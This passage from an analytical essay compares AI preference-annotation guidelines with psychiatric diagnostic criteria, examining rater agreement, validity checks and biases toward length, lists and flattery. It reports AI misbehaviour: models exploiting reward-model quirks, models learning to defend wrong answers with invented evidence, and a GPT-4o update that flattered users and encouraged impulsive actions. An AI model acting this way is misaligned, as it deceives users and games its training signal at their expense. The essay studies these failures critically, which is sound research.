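The comparison with psychiatry is weaker for guidelines that state a policy. If a company decides that its assistant must never reveal a private person's home address, a response that reveals one breaks the rule, and the rater has no further fact to determine. Kendler rejected the constitutive view of mental disorders, which holds that having a disorder is nothing more than meeting its criteria. The equivalent view is correct for a company rule, because breaking the rule just means doing what it forbids.

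*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach prescriptive annotation. The guidelines state one view, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. A social media company needs such labels to train software that enforces its content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions so that researchers can learn how opinions vary. Disagreement may therefore be the main finding of a descriptive project, whereas in a prescriptive project it means that the guidelines are unclear or someone misapplied them.

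When a guideline is purely a policy, the developer wants raters to agree because they followed the rule correctly. Their agreement doesn't show that the policy is good, just as agreement on who was homosexual couldn't settle whether homosexuality was a disorder.

Many guidelines both set policy and ask raters to measure something. OpenAI's decision to rank truthfulness above helpfulness was policy, which raters could only follow or ignore. But OpenAI also asked them to judge whether a response followed the user's intention, a fact about the user that they could get wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that raters might misjudge this intention because they had not written the prompts. The critics' worry about validity applies to instructions that ask for measurement, including a checklist for "helpful".

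Two raters with incompatible preferences can both be right, unlike two clinicians who give one patient incompatible diagnoses. A beginner who asks how to rename a file may want every step explained, while a programmer wants one line. If the developer writes guidelines that favor the short answer, raters will agree more, but only because the developer has chosen to serve the programmer.

Harvey and colleagues warn that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful when annotators are expressing preferences. But some disagreement is simply error. Anthropic's workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though the detailed guidelines warned them that the model invented websites. A low kappa could reflect careless raters, vague guidelines or users who want different things. OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison, so it couldn't have distinguished these causes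 or, in most cases, detected any disagreement.

### What training does to an omission

In another respect, preference guidelines are riskier than diagnostic criteria, because training changes a language model in whatever way raises its score. Some people learn which complaints will get them a diagnosis, but most patients would have the same symptoms even if the depression checklist left some out. A model trained on the five-feature checklist would learn to add an explanation, a warning and an offer of help to every answer, and would gain nothing by checking whether the user has an hour or a week.

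OpenAI's researchers told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility about what the model knew. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, though the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. The researchers suspected that, because of the instruction, raters had tended to favour hedged answers and the reward model had learned this tendency. They did not test the explanation by training a model without the instruction.

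Training could turn a mild preference into a habit. Suppose raters prefer a hedged answer to an otherwise equal one 60% of the time. By the reward model's formula, the hedged answer then scores ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.405 points, higher.

OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the model moved away from its starting behaviour. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, and no other terms affect the result, then the odds of a hedged answer rise by a factor of e^(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58. A model that hedged half of its answers before training would hedge about 98% of them afterward. A heavier penalty would limit this increase, but it would also limit what the model learns from the raters' good judgments.

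Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model to score highly on only the first. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two reward models gave similar scores. Beyond that, the first gave the language model's responses higher scores than the second did, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit quirks of the first. The test can't detect anything the raters consistently overlooked or their guidelines left out, because both halves of the data would have the same gap.

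The *Autorubric* experiment gives only limited support to this worry. Its model improved more on style than on facts, even though the rubrics included factual criteria, but facts may just be harder for a small model to learn. Researchers do take the general problem seriously, and one paper cited in *RubricArmor* proposes a method for stopping models from gaming their rubrics.

### Guidelines are easier to test and revise

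Developers can correct a bad annotation rule more quickly than psychiatry can correct a bad diagnostic criterion. The American Psychiatric Association took 14 years to move from DSM-III to DSM-IV, with one revision in between. OpenAI changed its rating instructions during a single project as it found them confusing or inconsistent, and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room.

Developers can also randomly assign raters to different instructions and compare the results, an experiment the DSM-III task force never ran. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. One group gave its personal opinion, one received a short definition of hate speech, and one received detailed guidelines.

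| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because the annotators were randomly assigned and labeled the same posts, this is much stronger evidence than any comparison between DSM-II and DSM-III. Detailed guidelines made the annotators agree, but the short definition did not help, even though it explicitly required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group. The personal-opinion group agreed about as often as OpenAI's raters did, but its kappa was far lower because its annotators used one label for most posts.

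The experiment concerned hate speech rather than preferences between AI responses, and it measured only agreement. To learn whether the detailed guidelines gave better labels, the researchers would have needed to judge the labels against something other than the guidelines. Such experiments are cheap, but developers don't necessarily run them. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that the effect of different instructions on the data and the resulting model needed more study.

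Revising a guideline doesn't change the labels that raters have already produced. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline led them to each label. If a developer later decides that a rule about hedging was a mistake, it can't tell which of its old comparisons depended on that rule. The paper proposes recording the relevant guidelines with every label, so that a developer could find the affected labels and have raters redo them. The genetics teams that Hyman worried about had a similar problem, because they had recorded little beyond a DSM diagnosis.

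## Are consistent preference labels valid ones?

Annotation teams often treat consistent labels as valid, even when they know better. Several of the 10 researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed acknowledged that raters can agree closely and still be wrong, but aimed for high agreement anyway because they felt outsiders would not accept the labels without it. One complained of "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing.

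Yet many researchers don't report agreement properly, or at all. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and found that 26 gave no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to cover known kinds of problem, so the share may not be typical. But Jafari and colleagues cite a separate review, which found that most major papers on training models from human feedback also omit agreement statistics.

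Psychiatrists can test a diagnosis against validators such as the course of an illness or the health of a patient's relatives. Harvey and colleagues describe similar checks for annotation, borrowed from the social sciences. A team can check whether raters give the same answers when asked again, whether the guideline covers the whole concept, and whether the labels match other good measures of that concept. It can also check whether the labels depend on things they shouldn't and whether they predict outcomes that matter.

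### Asking the same rater again

Agreement is whether different raters give the same answer, and stability is whether one rater gives the same answer again later. Measuring both can help explain why raters disagree. If two raters disagree but each gives the same answer a month later, they probably have different standards. If neither gives the same answer again, they may have been guessing.

Few researchers run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting whether annotators agreed with themselves. One interviewee seemed surprised by the idea of having people check their own work, and said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

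Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for pairs of very similar items that the same person happened to have scored. In PRISM, people score AI responses, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is, both on 100-point scales. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

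The PRISM pairs included 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to the same response to the same prompt. One annotator scored a friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real view and answered because the task required it. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people put together on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can look balanced or evasive depending on what the reader has in mind.

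These proportions are rough because the researchers inferred each cause from the content and scores without asking the annotators. They had also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the figures don't show how many ratings in the whole dataset are non-attitudes.

PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing. A person's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same help. With only three pairs, the result depends heavily on whether the prompts in each pair really meant the same thing.

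Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

The remaining annotators' labels may not be better. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from the scale. An annotator who gave 100 to everything would pass any stability check, but the scores would be useless for telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

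A stability check also can't detect a rater who consistently applies the wrong idea. In their example, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third takes it to mean practical. Each might repeat their own answers every month. To find the difference, a developer would have to ask the raters what they thought the word meant, or test whether different groups of raters respond differently to the same items.

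### Checking what the guideline covers

A developer can prevent some of these misunderstandings by checking the guideline before anyone uses it. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, explain how with an example from psychiatry. The Beck Depression Inventory is a multiple-choice questionnaire from 1961 that measures the severity of depression. In 1982, Moran compared its questions with the nine DSM-III criteria for depression. The questionnaire covered six well, covered sleep and eating only in part, and left out agitation.

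This check needs a good list to compare against. Moran defined depression by the DSM-III criteria, although the people who wrote them had settled parts of that list by discussion. Helpfulness has no list with even that much authority, so developers have to write down what the word should cover before they can look for gaps.

One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described a practical way to do this. The interviewee's team asked people who knew the underlying theory to rate each proposed label for clarity, brevity, practicality and fit with the theory. If the developer of the five-feature checklist for "helpful" had done the same, a reviewer would probably have noticed that the checklist ignored whether the advice was correct.

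Caban cites an analysis that sorted nearly 195,000 test questions for AI models by the capabilities listed in the European Union's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31% concerned reliable performance. No question concerned evading human oversight. A developer could similarly count how many of its preference comparisons give raters any chance to penalise a factual error.

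### Comparing labels with other evidence

Raters can apply a guideline badly even when it covers the right things. A developer can check for this by comparing the raters' labels with another sound measure of the same concept, which psychologists call a test of convergent validity. Harvey and colleagues think this is nearly impossible with most existing datasets, because researchers rarely explain clearly what their labels mean. They cite a review of text collections that annotators had marked for negation, such as the use of "not". A third of the collections had no guidelines, and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent ones.

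Developers can make the comparison by having people judge the same responses again. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes such a test on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. An influence function estimates how much a single training example changes what a model learns. The researchers used it to find the 100 labels most likely to reflect a bias towards length, and another 100 that seemed to reflect sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user. Annotators then chose the more helpful response in each pair without knowing the original rater's choice.

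In the group with suspected length bias, the originally chosen responses often contained factual errors, while the rejected ones were relatively accurate. In the sycophancy group, the chosen responses included excessive apologies and subjective remarks, while the rejected ones were more factual and neutral.

The researchers were also the annotators, but they shuffled the pairs and hid the original labels, which made it harder for them to favour the result they expected. The test shows that some labels in a widely used dataset reward the wrong thing, but not how many, because the researchers examined the labels they already suspected most. They also acknowledge that people interpret "helpful" differently, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the first rater was wrong.

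### Length, lists and flattery

If raters are judging quality, their choices shouldn't depend on features unrelated to quality. One way to test this is to check whether a model can use the data to predict something the data shouldn't contain. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of language-understanding tests in which a model could often identify which annotator had written an example. The examples reflected their writers' habits as well as facts about language.

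Length is the best-known suspected source of bias in preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which raters tended to choose the longer of two responses. They may not have been biased, because a longer response often contains more useful information. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers tried two ways of stopping reward models from favouring length. Both made the models worse at predicting people's choices overall. On prompts where length mattered and raters preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. This suggests that raters sometimes had a good reason to prefer the longer response, but the experiment used raters' choices as its standard, and the validity of those choices is in doubt.

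Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from content in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each of these five features, three people chose between the responses in each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority choice. They then compared these choices with those of four reward models and three AI graders.

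People did better on this test than the models did. On average, they were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of these features (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to favor one (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. People chose the flattering version about half the time, whereas AI graders chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

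The reward models may have learned some of these preferences from small imbalances in human labels. The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data. When only one of the two responses used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The raters may have judged all of those pairs correctly, since a well-organised answer is often better. But a reward model can learn from the same labels to prefer lists, and in the controlled pairs the models preferred the list 89.5% of the time.

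The people in the experiment also liked lists, so the reward models disagreed with them least on this feature, about 15% of the time. If people prefer lists only because they look thorough, comparing the models with a human majority can't reveal it. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the models by training them on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version lost, but this reduced disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

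### When people like the worse answer

Labels should also predict something that users or experts care about. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees thought labels were valid if a model trained on them made accurate predictions, but this depends on what the model has to predict. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which annotators marked the emotions on people's faces at particular moments in a video. The developers then judged the labels by whether a model could identify someone as generally sad, which is different from looking sad at a particular moment.

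Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people's ratings of advice relate to its effects on them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict, in the role of someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either endorsed that person's actions or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

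In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. But they were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship in the first experiment, and 10% less willing in the second. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 version in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports the same kind of harm. Training a model on the quality ratings would reward advice that made people less willing to make amends.

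The experiments measured people's stated intentions straight afterwards, not whether they apologised. In the second experiment, the conflicts were the participants' own and nobody had judged who was to blame, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Each person also rated only one version, whereas preference annotators usually choose between two.

That difference may help explain why raters chose the flattering response only about half the time in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment. They were probably judging flattery meant for someone else, whereas the people in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment were being flattered themselves. If so, paid raters may resist flattery better than users do. But *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of raters' preferences, so paid raters are not immune.

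Correctness is a simpler outcome to check. The same paper cites a study in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers more convincingly, using invented or selective evidence. People approved of the models' answers more often, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An update released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

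Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the pre-launch tests measured it.

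The test with users compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These are separate measures, so their agreement may have been reassuring. But all three depend on whether people enjoy using the model, and measures, like raters, can agree because they share a flaw. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy made people more willing to come back, so higher use would not have been a warning sign.

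OpenAI's account is the company's own early assessment, and it gives no figures for how much each change contributed. It also concerns feedback from users rather than labels from raters following guidelines. If the main reward signal was limiting sycophancy, it was more valid than the thumbs ratings in this respect.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction after several months is better evidence than a quick thumbs-up, because some users will have found out by then that the advice was bad. But users who still enjoy the flattery will report that they are satisfied. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy directly and let doubts from expert testers block a launch.

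### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Outcomes can take months to appear, so developers often use experts' judgments instead. This works best if the experts agree on what a good response is. Jafari and colleagues tested whether psychiatrists agree.

The researchers wrote prompts in which imaginary users described problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and drug use, with varying severity and directness. Four AI models, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists then rated all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. The researchers had given the psychiatrists a detailed rubric and a 90-minute training session, in which they practised on other examples and discussed their differences.

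Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which suits numerical ratings better than kappa does. It divides the variation in scores by its sources:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between raters + remaining variance)

If scores differ only because some responses are better than others, the ICC is 1. It falls if one rater is stricter than another, which adds variance between raters, or if raters rank the responses differently, which adds to the remaining variance. On the scale the researchers used, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

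| Factor | ICC for one rater | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

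A single rater's reliability was poor on every factor. With all the factors pooled, the ICC was 0.269, meaning only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. Averaging three raters' scores improves reliability, but not enough. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.80 on boundaries would require averaging the scores of 42 psychiatrists.

These figures make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it was. The ICC depends on how much the responses differ, much as kappa depends on the base rate. If four modern chatbots give fairly similar answers, even small differences between raters will produce a low ICC. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by about half a point on average, ranging from 0.46 points for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to 0.60 for suicidal thoughts or hallucinations. That deviation may not matter for a response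 that scores around 4, but it could if a developer blocks everything below 4.

The disagreement was much larger over boundaries, or how clearly a response explained what an AI can't do. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance, mainly because Rater C almost always gave a low score and Rater A almost always gave a higher one. The ICC was slightly positive, so the two did not rank the responses in opposite orders.

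Interviews after the ratings explained the gap. Rater C gave a high score only if the response included a reminder that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing someone qualified. Both rules make sense. Rater C pointed out that the model has no information about how isolated users are or whom they can turn to, so it should be open about its limits. Rater A thought it unreasonable to expect more from a single reply.

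The psychiatrists also had different overall priorities. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Rater C emphasised culture, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another. None of the eight factors is specifically about culture, so Rater C could express this concern only through the scores for other factors.

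Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that more training would not have fixed this. The scores on boundaries are good evidence for this, since they match the rules that Raters A and C described. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, because people can find a philosophy to justify their scores afterward. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a score reflected a firm standard or a passing impression.

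The study shows that qualified experts with the same rubric and training can disagree badly, but three raters are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists. Because only one rater held each outlook, we also can't tell whether their ratings reflected that outlook or their general strictness. All three had trained in the United States, and the researchers deliberately chose people with different specialities and theoretical backgrounds, which probably increased disagreement. OpenAI did the opposite in 2022 by favouring raters who agreed with its researchers, so neither group shows how much a typical set of experts would agree.

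The study also can't show which psychiatrist was right. As Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance, so a panel that agreed might still predict badly. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, and keeping their ratings separate where they disagree. A developer would then have to decide openly whose standard to follow, instead of averaging Raters A and C into a standard that neither holds.

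### Choosing between two guidelines

A stricter rubric could have ended the disagreement over boundaries. Suppose it had allowed a 4 or 5 only if the response included a sentence saying that it came from an AI. All three psychiatrists could have checked for that sentence, and their agreement would have been close to perfect. But the study did not show that the sentence makes users safer. The rule might protect people who would otherwise rely on the chatbot too much, or it might only reward models for repeating a disclaimer.

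One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees changed a labeling rule to raise agreement and thought the labels lost information as a result. The team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, such as remarks about a woman wanting sex. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting each other, so annotators couldn't agree whether an exchange contained one such remark or three. The team decided to label longer passages, which made agreement easier, but three remarks in a passage now counted as one. The interviewee regretted this because a jury that hears the same suggestion five times is likely to be more affected than one that hears it once.

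This is the closest of these cases to what critics say happened with DSM-III, but it rests on one person's recollection, and the team didn't test either set of labels against an outside measure. The experiment with hate-speech guidelines used random assignment but measured only agreement. None of these researchers compared labels from a looser and a tighter guideline against an outside measure, so their work doesn't show how often a tighter guideline makes preference labels less valid.

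Such a test would not be hard to run. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 pairs of responses to people with computer problems. An engineer has tried both responses in each pair and found that one fixes the problem and the other doesn't. Two raters, who can only read the responses, label every pair under a broad guideline to choose the response more likely to work. Two similar raters label the same pairs using a checklist, for which they count numbered steps, explanations and warnings.

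| | Broad guideline | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose the working response | 600 | 620 |
| Both choose the other response | 100 | 320 |
| The raters disagree | 300 | 60 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 94% |
| Kappa, with chance agreement at 50% | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Labels that match the engineer's result | 75% | 65% |

The developer will adopt the checklist if it looks only at agreement, but will keep the broad guideline if it looks at the engineer's results. The choice matters even more if the developer discards the pairs on which raters disagree. The broad guideline then leaves 700 labels, of which 86% are right, while the checklist leaves 940, of which only 66% are right. Switching to the checklist would add 20 correct labels and 220 wrong ones to the training data.

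A tighter guideline doesn't have to do this. Another one might require raters to look up whether each command exists in the user's version of the software. Both raters might then choose the working response in 850 pairs and the other response in 90, and disagree on 60. Agreement would again be 94%, but 88% of the labels would be right. Someone who saw only the agreement figure couldn't tell this guideline from the checklist.

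The engineer wouldn't need to test all 1,000 pairs. With one label per pair under each guideline, chance could easily explain a gap of 10 percentage points in a sample of 100 pairs, but probably not in a sample of 400.

Random mistakes by the engineer wouldn't change which guideline looks better. But the developer could choose the wrong guideline if it replaced the engineer with a panel of people who only read the responses. If the panel also liked numbered steps and warnings, its mistakes would resemble those made with the checklist, and the checklist could score better on both measures.
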